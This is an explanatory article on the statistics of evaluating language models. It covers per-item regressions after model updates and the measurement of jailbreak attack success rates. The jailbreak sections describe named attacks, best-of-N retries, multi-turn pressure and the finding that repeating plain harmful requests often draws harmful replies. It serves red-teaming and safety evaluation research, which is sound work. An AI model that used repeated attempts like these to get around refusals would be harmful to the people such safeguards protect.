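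They then estimated how much lower the models' scores would be on new photographs that were truly as easy as the old ones, using three methods:

| Method | Remaining gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Match again using the 40 new annotators | 5.7 points |
| Same, with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points |

Matching again still leaves some bias, because measurements from 40 annotators are also noisy. The jackknife repeats the calculation with one annotator left out at a time to estimate how the bias changes with the number of annotators, and so roughly what the result would be with an unlimited number. It works best when the bias is proportional to one divided by the number of annotators. That was only approximately true here, and Engstrom and colleagues think the jackknife still corrected too little.

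The last method resembles beta-binomial shrinkage, but it models the true selection frequencies in each set with a mixture of three beta distributions, which can fit more shapes than a single one. It then fits a smooth curve for how accuracy depends on the true frequency, and uses both to calculate the accuracy on a properly matched set. The remaining gap was 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so noisy matching accounts for about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

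New annotations alone cut the gap by half, so the case for a large bias doesn't depend on the model, although the exact share does. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from how the sets were built. The model doesn't account for some annotators being stricter than others. Two groups of annotators, working years apart and perhaps to different standards, had accepted the original photographs, while only the later group had accepted the new ones.

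The correction also weakened the apparent evidence that researchers hadn't tuned their models too closely to the original photographs. Before it, each point of improvement on the original test went with 1.13 points on the new one. Afterwards the figure was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so improvements on the new test were no longer clearly larger than on the original.

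## Finding which individual items became worse

If an update lowered the average refusal rate, the team will also want to know which requests the new model handles worse, so that it can study them and fix the problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, 90 passed before the update and failed after it. Those 90 are a poor list of the items that got worse, because about 36 items would have gone from pass to fail without any update. The list also omits some items that did get worse. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the new model still passes the item half the time, and when it does, a single run shows no change.

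### Negative flips

The older practice is to run each version once and list the negative flips, the items that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. The term comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) wanted to prevent updates that improve photo software on average but make it mislabel pictures it used to label correctly. In one comparison, two copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3 percent accurate but differed on 10.4 percent of the photographs. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2 percent of photographs. A network like this normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so these flips were real differences between the copies, even though they came from chance in training.

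Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of items, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of items the old model got right. The 5.2 percent would be 6.6 percent under Sheng and Lu's definition. Yan and colleagues also report a relative rate, which is the number of negative flips divided by the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. For two models with the same accuracy, this rate equals 1 − φ, where φ is the correlation between their results.

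Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied the idea to language model updates and trained small add-ons that reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent. They also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake.

When a model samples its answers, a negative flip can be due to chance alone. To measure how often this happens, Xu and Wu compared three upgrades among GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items, which gives 2,700 comparisons of one item under two models. They used 50 runs per model to judge whether each item had changed, then checked what one randomly chosen run per model would have shown.

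| Verdict from 50 runs per model | Negative flip in single runs | No negative flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 | 115 | 202 |
| Reliably better | 8 | 247 | 255 |
| Practically the same | 26 | 1,842 | 1,868 |
| Unclear | 54 | 321 | 375 |
| Total | 175 | 2,525 | 2,700 |

Only half of the 175 negative flips were reliable regressions, and the single runs detected only 43 percent of the 202 regressions. These proportions would differ on other tests, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied.

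The old model's confidence doesn't dependably separate luck from real change. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of items, one that flipped after an update and one that stayed correct. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident on the flipped item in 74 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the update. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the figure was only 44 to 64 percent, and random guessing would give 50.

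Some safety researchers rerun the original model to measure noise. *SafeStart* (2026) tests whether models that use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token become less safe when they use even fewer. It counts flips from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe on 472 harmful requests, with greedy decoding. In 84 comparisons between reruns of unchanged models, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. This is a good check on an average, but it is little help in judging a list of individual items, because 30 flips in each direction would give a net change of zero.

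### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face the same question when a patient's depression score falls after therapy, because scores also vary from week to week in people who haven't changed. Many use the Reliable Change Index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax described in 1991. It divides the change in a person's score by the standard error of a difference, which is the typical gap between two measurements when nothing has changed. If errors follow a bell curve, the index for someone who hasn't changed will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so psychologists call a change beyond those limits reliable.

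Cacioli adapts this to language models in *Beyond the Mean*, with an item in place of the patient and the share of ten runs that pass in place of the score. If SD is the standard deviation of the pass shares across items and R is the reliability of a ten-run average, then

error of one pass share = SD × √(1 − R)

error of a difference = √(old model's error² + new model's error²)

index = (new pass share − old pass share) / error of a difference

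The published errors are 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1, which makes the error of a difference 0.085. Suppose an item passes 9 of 10 runs with Llama 3 and 6 of 10 with Llama 3.1. The index is

(0.6 − 0.9) / 0.085 = −3.5

so the item is reliably worse. A fall from 9 passes to 8 gives −1.2, which could easily be chance, and a fall from 9 to 7 gives −2.4. With this error, a change of two runs in ten is therefore enough.

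On the 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Cacioli got these results:

| Update | Change in accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The small gains in accuracy were the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual items. Among items that changed reliably, the median shift was 50 points for Llama and 90 points for Qwen, so a typical Qwen item went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, or the reverse. The two models mostly changed on different items.

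Cacioli then compared the Llama results with single greedy runs. The greedy runs showed a change on 329 items, but 83 of these (25 percent) had not changed reliably over ten runs. They also missed 179 (42 percent) of the 425 items that had changed reliably. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 25 percent as a share of unchanged items. The greedy runs flagged only about 5 percent of the unchanged items.

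Not all of these disagreements are errors in the greedy runs. If an item's p at temperature 0.7 falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the most likely answer may have changed from right to wrong. Every greedy run would then show the change, while ten sampled runs would rarely detect the drop in p. The change would affect a service that runs the model at temperature 0.

The paper also gives two different figures for how many Llama items changed reliably. After excluding items on which neither version ever varied, it reports 44.7 percent of the remaining 952 (426 items) in one place and 62.1 percent (591 items) in another. It probably used two thresholds. For all 2,000 items, the published values of μ and ρ imply an error of a difference of about 0.107, not 0.085. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.21, so an item would have to change by three runs in ten instead of two. For the Qwen pair, both calculations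 require a change of two runs, and the paper's two Qwen figures agree. The figure of 10.3 percent for Llama items that got reliably worse seems to come from the stricter threshold.

### One error size for every item

The index uses the same error for every item, although an item with p = 0.5 varies much more than one with p = 0.99. This table shows how often ten runs before and ten after would make an unchanged item look reliably worse:

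| p | Threshold of two runs | Threshold of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 13% |

A threshold of 1.96 should falsely flag an unchanged item as worse about 2.5 percent of the time. The actual rate is close to zero for very reliable items and up to ten times too high for the least reliable ones. The least reliable items will therefore be heavily overrepresented on the list of flagged items.

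We can estimate the number of false alarms by imagining that Cacioli had compared Llama 3 with itself. If p follows a beta distribution with the published μ and ρ, about 45 of the 2,000 items would look worse with the three-run threshold and about 115 with the two-run threshold. The paper reports 206 and 270 for the real update, so false alarms could make up as much as a fifth of the first list and two-fifths of the second.

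Cacioli considers the single error cautious because calculating separate errors for easy and hard items flagged even more changes. But it can't be cautious for items with p near 0.5, because the true error of their difference is 0.22, more than twice the value the index uses.

Cacioli suggests a beta-binomial or hierarchical model as a remedy, since both allow for differences between items. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such models to analyse its tests. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, it found that a beta-binomial model fitted the success rates better than an ordinary binomial one.

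The index also depends on how the researcher measures reliability. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated patients who had not changed. In samples of 25, the index flagged 11 to 30 percent of them, although the cut-off should have flagged about 10 percent. They suspect this happens because researchers often calculate reliability from how well the questions in one sitting agree with each other, which misses variation between sittings. Cacioli's repeated runs avoid that problem, but they would miss any difference between the days on which a team tests the old and new models.

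### False alarms over many items

Even if the error for every item is estimated correctly, testing many items produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items really got worse and the test finds all of them. At the usual 5 percent level, the test would also flag about 49 of the other 980 by chance, and about half of those would look worse. The team's list of worsened items would then contain 20 real regressions and about 25 false ones.

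Instead of limiting false alarms among unchanged items, a team can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the list that is wrong. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the items by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. It then finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than

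0.05 × k / (number of items)

and accepts the first k items. To list 20 of 1,000 items, the 20th p-value must be at most 0.001.

Xu and Wu calculate their p-values with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that randomly dividing an item's passes and failures between the two models would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. The test accounts for each item's own variability, so it doesn't need an error common to all items. The next table shows how far an item's pass rate has to fall for the item to count as worse if the old model passed it every time.

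| Runs per version (K) | Passes left, if the team tests one item | Passes left, to list 20 of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | Impossible |
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 2 (20%) |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 10 (50%) |
| 50 | 44 (88%) | 39 (78%) |
| 100 | 94 (94%) | 89 (89%) |

Ten runs per version can therefore detect only very large drops in an item's pass rate. If the old model always refused a request and the new one refuses it half the time, the request wouldn't be identified as worse. With a single run per version, no item's change can be significant, and none of the 457 reliable changes that Xu and Wu found could have been detected.

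Fifty runs of each version on 1,000 items would take 100,000 runs, but a team can avoid most of them by working in two stages. It first uses a few runs to pick candidates, then tests only those candidates with fresh runs of both versions, because reusing the first runs would bring back the selection error. For the 90 items that went from pass to fail, the second stage would take 9,000 runs. But it can't recover regressions that the first stage missed, and in Xu and Wu's data, single runs missed more than half of the regressions.

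Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use the same split in automated searches for patterns in a model's behaviour. They use half of the queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them. Without such a test, 40 to 95 percent of the patterns the search methods reported were false. Testing reduced this share to around the target of 10 percent, but the searches also found 36 percent fewer real patterns on average.

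After reading the items flagged as worse, a team may notice that many are requests written as fiction and conclude that the update weakened refusals of such requests. Because the flagged items suggested this conclusion, the team should test it on new requests written as fiction.

### What a permutation check can show

Researchers often check a count of changed items by shuffling the data to remove any real effect. Cacioli shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times and took as the chance level the count that only 5 percent of shuffles exceeded. For Qwen, 254 items got worse, below the chance level of 299. This result does not show that all of Qwen's deteriorations were noise.

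However, 299 is almost exactly the level we would get by tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 560 Qwen items that changed reliably got better or worse. If that is what the shuffling did, it kept the number of changed items fixed, so it could test only whether one direction was more common than the other, not whether the items had changed at all. Qwen's 306 improvements slightly exceeded 299, so its deteriorations had to fall short. The noise in Qwen's results is also much too small to explain a median shift of 90 points.

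For Llama, the 321 improvements and the 270 deteriorations both exceeded the chance level of 229. A consistent coin-toss check can't produce this result, because at most one direction can account for more than half of the changes. A chance level of 229 matches coin tosses for 426 items, but the two counts add up to 591, so the check probably mixed the two thresholds.

Xu and Wu shuffled individual runs instead. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from the two models, randomly reassigned them to the models and repeated the classification. An item that passes half the time stays just as unreliable after the shuffle, so this method does measure noise. The chance level was zero for all three upgrades on all three benchmarks, while the test classified 12 to 24 percent of the items as changed.

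Their result still doesn't guarantee that all 457 changes are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a looser cut-off when many items have changed, so the cut-off was looser for the real data than for the shuffled data, which contained no real changes. The procedure's 5 percent limit would allow about 23 false discoveries among the 457. There are probably fewer, because Xu and Wu also required a change of at least 20 points.

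### Regression toward the middle

In *Beyond the Mean*, the items on which the old models did best mostly got worse, and those on which they did worst mostly improved. Of the 187 Llama items left after the exclusions with a starting pass share of at least 0.8, 105 got reliably worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression toward the middle of the range.

Luck in the ten baseline runs can explain very little of the decline in these items. Llama 3's ten-run reliability is 0.973, so an item that passed all ten runs should pass about 98 percent of new runs. That is a fall of about 2 points, compared with a median reliable change of 50 points.

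Some of the pattern is arithmetic. An item that starts at 0.9 can't rise by 0.2, so it can get reliably worse but not reliably better. The rest must be real changes on particular items, like the differences between Schröder's retrained models. These changes also move extreme scores toward the middle, because the items on which the old model scored highest have the most room to fall.

The exclusions made the pattern look stronger than it was. Cacioli left out 1,048 items whose pass share was 0 or 1 with both versions, since no change was visible on them. Llama 3 had a pass share of 0 or 1 on 1,430 items, and the other 382 stayed in the analysis only because Llama 3.1 gave a different result. Among the items that Llama 3 always passed, Cacioli therefore kept those that fell and dropped those that held steady. Cacioli found that 56 percent of the high-scoring items got worse, but Llama 3 always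 passed 524 items in the full set, so the true share can't be more than 105 in 524, or 20 percent.

A team can check for luck in the baseline by sorting items by their pass rate on half of the baseline runs and measuring their baseline pass rate on the other half. If the high-scoring items still fall by about as much, luck doesn't explain the drop. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a similar split for a questionnaire in which models describe themselves, choosing the questions on one half of the runs and recalculating the questionnaire's reliability on the other.

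### Why the same items fail twice

If a team reruns the new model and many of the same items fail again, this may not prove that the failures are real. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) withdraws an argument that relied on this kind of repetition. Fetanat had trained a model to write code using GRPO, a method that rewards answers scoring above the average of several attempts at the same problem. Two training runs with different random seeds changed the results on overlapping sets of problems, and Fetanat had argued that chance would not produce so much overlap.

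Chance changes happen mostly on items that the model passes only some of the time, so two sets of chance changes will overlap heavily. The calculation understated this overlap because it assumed that chance changes are equally likely on every item. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items always pass and the other 200 pass half the time. Two reruns of the unchanged model would each differ from the first run on about 100 items. The two sets would share about 50 items, because all the changes fall on the same 200. If the changes were spread evenly over all 1,000 items, the sets would share about 10.

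Any item that changed in both runs had to change in the same direction, because both runs were compared with the same baseline and each result was either solved or unsolved. For example, if the baseline result was a pass and both later results differ from it, both must be failures. Fetanat had also counted this matching direction as evidence, but it was guaranteed by the comparison.

The same mistake is easy to make with refusals. The old model may have failed half the time on a request that the new model fails three times in a row, and the only way to find out is to run the old model more times. Shuffling individual runs, as Xu and Wu do, gives the right chance level because it preserves how unreliable each item is.

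### Making a list of weakened refusals

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, so Cacioli's percentages don't carry over to refusals. They may not carry over to current models on the same test either. The Llama and Qwen models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Xu and Wu found that few MMLU-Pro questions gave varied results on the GPT models they tested. Refusals can vary a lot, as Larsen found, but how much they vary depends on the model, the subject and the judge.

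Smaller changes also matter in safety testing. Under Xu and Wu's rules, a fall from 50 passes in 50 runs to 46 would count as practically the same, but for a dangerous request it would mean 8 percent of attempts now get through. Lowering the 20-point minimum wouldn't help much by itself. When Xu and Wu reduced it to 10 points, the share of instruction-following items that got worse between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rose only from 8.3 to 9.0 percent, because 50 runs can't confirm many smaller changes. A team that cares about small losses needs more runs on its most dangerous requests. It might also accept a false discovery rate of 20 percent instead of 5, since missing a lost refusal is worse than reading a few extra outputs.

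Someone should still read the outputs, because a reliable change isn't always harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol did reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 13.3 percent of the instruction-following items, and its average score fell by 3.9 points. When the scorer ignored minor formatting differences, the drop shrank to 0.04 points. A refusal test could have a similar problem if the new model refuses in words the judge doesn't recognize.

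## Jailbreak tests and repeated attempts

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a reply a judge labels harmful. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts per request, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one harmful reply. If the model refuses an attempt with probability p, the attempt succeeds with probability q = 1 − p.

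### Requests refused once and prompts that worked once

Many testers keep only the requests that the model refused in plain form, then credit the attack with every harmful reply that follows. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with μ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6, the model first refused 900. An attack with no effect would still appear to succeed in 4 percent of single attempts on those 900, which is the same false decline as before. If p follows a beta distribution, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful reply on 14 percent of the 900 requests, and 100 attempts on 26 percent. The filter therefore exaggerates the attack's effect more when a test allows more attempts.

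Testers may also try many attack prompts and save those that worked. On average, the saved prompts will work less often the next time. Suppose 1,000 prompts succeed 20 percent of the time on average, with a single-run reliability of 0.5. About 200 would succeed on the first attempt, but only about 120 of those would succeed on the second. The drop can be much larger when a search stops at its first success. If every candidate prompt has a 1 percent chance of working, the search will need about 100 candidates on average, and the prompt it saves will still have only a 1 percent chance of working again.

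Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) begin *The Great Pretender* with their experience of a published attack. Its reported success rate was 80 percent, but the prompts it produced worked in only about five of ten attempts, even on the model they were built for. The two figures come from different models, so selecting prompts that succeeded by luck may not fully explain the gap.

### Three rates with one name

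Researchers use "attack success rate" for at least three quantities. For K independent attempts at one request, they are:

success per attempt = q

success at least once in K attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^K

success every time in K attempts = q^K

| Success per attempt (q) | At least once in 10 | Every time in 10 | At least once in 100 | Every time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Practically 0 | 63% | Practically 0 |
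| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% | Practically 100% | 0.003% |

An attacker who needs only one harmful reply cares about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The chance that every attempt succeeds is more useful for judging whether a prompt works reliably, and the success rate per attempt determines the expected number of harmful replies. Comparing prompts on different measures can reverse their ranking. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time scores 63 percent if at least one of 100 attempts must succeed, while a prompt that works 90 percent of the time scores 35 percent if all ten attempts must succeed.

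Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a mismatch like this in a published comparison of two attacks. Generation Exploitation's 89 percent success rate came from the best of 392 replies per request, while GCG's 31 percent came from a single reply. With 392 attempts, even a request with q = 0.01 would yield a harmful reply 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

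They argue that two success rates are comparable if the quantities being estimated are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. The 392 attempts violate the first condition, and a poor judge violates the second. They don't object to using jailbreaks just to find examples of harmful behaviour, which doesn't require a rate.

### Giving the plain request as many attempts

A jailbreak attack with many attempts differs from a single plain request in both wording and number of attempts. To find out what the wording adds, the tester has to send the plain request as many times as the attack.

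This control can be hard to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83 percent of the requests got at least one reply that their judge rated harmful. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests with about 50 attempts each. The best jailbreak reached 88 percent on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60. That study also reported a baseline of 31 percent for the plain requests, but it sent each one only once.

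The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different judges and the repeated plain requests ran at an unusually high temperature of 2.0. Many of the 160 requests also aren't really harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The 83 percent figure shows that the published baseline was too weak, but it is poor evidence that the model is unsafe.

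Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. On one model, Vicuna 7B, the DeepInception attack succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one reply per request, while the rewriting attack succeeded on 64 percent with up to 25 replies. When both attacks could use up to five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66 percent and rewriting on 16 percent. For this second comparison, the researchers also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. They didn't repeat either test.

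Even with equal limits, we can't tell how much DeepInception adds. A single plain request succeeded 24 percent of the time on Vicuna. If the same 12 of the 50 requests always succeed and the rest never do, five plain attempts would also give 24 percent. If every request has q = 0.24, they would give 75 percent. DeepInception's 66 percent lies between these two figures, so its wording might raise the success rate a lot or even lower it. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test five plain attempts, but they recommend this control for future tests.

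*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks. It first allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, then limited every attack to ten, with few retries and no restarts. On GPT-5, XTeaming's success rate fell from 56.6 to 31.8 percent, while Crescendo's barely changed, from 24.1 to 24.8 percent. Much of XTeaming's apparent advantage over Crescendo therefore came from extra search.

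### Fifty requests, 100 times each

Repeating the plain request also shows how little a single refusal proves. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. When they had sent each request once in their main test, all three of their judges had put the success rate at zero. With 100 replies per request, the results were:

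| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Model judge with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

The zero and the 50 percent are consistent. If every request had a q of about 0.7 percent, half of them would yield a harmful reply within 100 attempts, but a single pass through all 50 would produce no harmful replies 71 percent of the time. If a model refuses all of 50 randomly chosen requests once, its average q could still be as high as 5.8 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval).

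The gap between the judges matters just as much. Keyword matching checks only for refusal phrases, so it counted some incoherent replies as successes. In the main test, the low-resource languages attack had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under keyword matching, at 96.0 percent, and the lowest under the model judge, at 2.7 percent.

A judge's false alarms also accumulate over attempts, because one is enough to count a request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies would flag at least one of 50 harmless replies for 39.5 percent of requests. With 100 replies, the figure would be 63 percent. Judges this accurate are hard to find. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the best of six judges wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of failed attacks in one set of replies and 3.9 percent in another. Plain refusals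 are probably easier to judge than those replies, and a judge's errors on similar replies tend to coincide, so false alarms would accumulate more slowly than in this calculation.

The 50 percent figure is uncertain. Nobody has validated this model judge on these replies, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the judge scored all 100 replies to each request or only one that another model had picked. The person who arrived at 42 percent had no fixed criteria. But even if the true figure were only 20 percent, the model would have given a harmful answer on another try to ten requests it had refused in the main test. Testers therefore can't treat a request as safe just because the model refused it once.

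### Ten harmful verdicts out of ten

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter rule for counting an attack as successful, which normally takes one harmful verdict from a judge. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96 to 80 percent. The rates didn't fall when the judge's temperature was set to zero.

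The paper concludes that published success rates are systematically inflated and that each is partly luck. The result at temperature zero suggests a narrower explanation. The paper mostly describes the ten verdicts as repeated calls to the judge, but one passage also mentions generating new replies. If the replies had been new each time, some would probably have been refusals, and the rates would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The ten verdicts therefore probably concern the same reply. If so, the 12 to 24 points measure how inconsistent the judge is, not how often the attack prompt fails.

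Requiring all ten verdicts to be harmful also doesn't correct a bias. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten replies, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. The judge flags each borderline reply as harmful half the time. One verdict per reply gives a success rate between 70 and 100 percent, and 85 percent on average. Requiring ten harmful verdicts gives 70 percent nearly every time, because a borderline reply has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten. This result is more repeatable, but the rule in effect treats all borderline replies as harmless. The opposite rule, which counts a reply as harmless only after ten harmless verdicts, would give nearly 100 percent.

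The right figure depends on whether the borderline replies are harmful, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge can't settle that. Requiring ten out of ten is reasonable for a tester who wants to count only clear successes. Averaging the ten verdicts instead gives a less noisy version of the usual rate and leaves the expected value at 85 percent.

The strict rule is also very sensitive to noise, since a reply that the judge flags 90 percent of the time gets ten harmful verdicts only 35 percent of the time. This probably explains the paper's largest effect, a fall in Crescendo's ten-out-of-ten rate from 86 to 32 percent when the judge's temperature rose from 0 to 1. The introduction describes the same 54 points as an increase in the single-verdict rate, which contradicts the results section.

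Some of the differences may also be less certain than they look. At least one set had only ten prompts, so a single flip changed the rate by 10 percentage points. The researchers report 1,000 prompts in the appendix, but the collection they drew from contains only 100 harmful requests. They also calculated confidence intervals as if five runs of the same prompt with different seeds were independent. If the correlation between those runs is 0.6, the correct standard error is about 1.8 times as large (√(1 + 4 × 0.6)).

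A judge at temperature zero is more repeatable but can still be wrong, and its errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack that succeeds half the time on each of two models, with a judge that correctly classifies 80 percent of each model's replies. The measured success rates are still different, at 60 and 46 percent. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 90 percent of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, but catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent for the second model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

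Another strict definition requires several judges to agree. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues counted only replies that three judges all labeled harmful, the success rate of an attack called CoA on GPT-5 fell from 81.1 to 20.8 percent, and CoA dropped from first to third among the five attacks.

### Predicting success at 1,000 attempts

Two attacks with the same success rate per attempt can have very different rates after many attempts, depending on how q varies across requests. In each row of this table, the average q is 1 percent:

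| How q varies across requests | At least once in 10 | At least once in 100 | At least once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 2% for half of them, 0 for the rest | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Beta distribution with b = 0.1 and a = 9.9 | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 100% for one in 100, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Success at large K depends mainly on how many requests have a small but nonzero q. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the temperature of two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, while others succeeded less often.

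Running 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the rate from fewer. They assume that q follows a beta distribution and find the parameters that make the observed number of successes on each request most likely. In the notation used earlier for p, the share of requests with no success after K attempts is then approximately

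[Γ(a + b) / Γ(a)] × K^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Dividing the expression for a large number of attempts, N, by the one for a smaller number, n, removes the gamma functions:

share unbroken after N = (share unbroken after n) × (n/N)^b

In the third row of the table, 78.3 percent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying that by (100/1,000)^0.1, or 0.794, predicts that 62.2 percent remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, which is a success rate of 37.8 percent. The exact rate is 37.3 percent. A larger b makes the success rate climb faster. One passage in the paper states the opposite about b, which the paper calls α, but the paper's formulas agree with the one above.

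Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true q, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method fails because it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with q = 0.005 has a 61 percent chance of no success in 100 attempts but less than a 1 percent chance of no success in 1,000.

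They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, the ADV-LLM attack did better than text augmentation with a single attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 75 percent for ADV-LLM and 93 percent for text augmentation, as scored by one of the judges.

The method assumes that no request is completely immune, because a beta distribution always predicts a success rate that approaches 100 percent as attempts increase. In the second row of the table, the true rate stops at 50 percent. The published tests don't show how serious this problem is, since the true rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72 percent in all 12 combinations. The method also predicts the success rate the judge will report, which includes any harmless replies the judge wrongly flags. A judge that wrongly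 flags one harmless reply in 1,000 could produce a success rate of 63 percent at 1,000 attempts even if no reply were harmful.

### Attempts within one conversation

In a long conversation, each message is another attempt, so the share of conversations with at least one failure rises with length even if the model's refusals don't weaken. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studied how well models keep refusing under pressure. It used 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five harmful aims and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Each conversation ended at its first failure.

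| Round | Conversations in progress | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 to 10 | 11 | 0 |

Over ten rounds of pressure, the models failed in 4 of 15 conversations, or 27 percent. Three of the four failures came in the first round, so they cannot be attributed to repeated pressure. The first-round failure rate was 20 percent, but with only 15 conversations, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 48 percent.

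Owiredu-Ashley notes that the failures came early, and suggests that the models may have refused more firmly as the conversations continued. The falling failure rate is weak evidence of that, because the cases that are easiest to jailbreak fail first and drop out. In the 11 conversations that reached round three, the models had already resisted two attempts, so the later failure rate would probably be lower even if the models' behaviour never changed.

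A tester could measure the effect of the conversation itself by comparing one ten-round conversation with ten separate first turns. If first-turn attacks succeed 20 percent of the time, ten fresh starts would break between 20 percent of the cases, if the same cases break every time, and 89 percent, if all are equally vulnerable. Full conversations broke 27 percent, which is near the bottom of that range. Because even the first message in these conversations was an attack, a second control would send the plain request in the first round.

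The number of attempts also differed slightly across models. The attacking model refused to write three of its messages, all in conversations with Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than its number of rounds suggests.

### How many requests a test needs

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that most jailbreak tests are too small to rank attacks or defences. They cite studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent, assuming the model always gives the same reply to a given request. With 25 successes on 50 requests, the interval would be about 36 to 64 percent. As the earlier variance formula shows, more attempts per request can't make up for having too few requests.

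Small differences in set-up add to the problem. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, filtering and numerical precision, the attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. They accept that full test sets can be too expensive for university researchers, but argue that the field spends more when each study picks its own subset, because later researchers have to rerun every earlier attack to make a fair comparison.

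### A worked report

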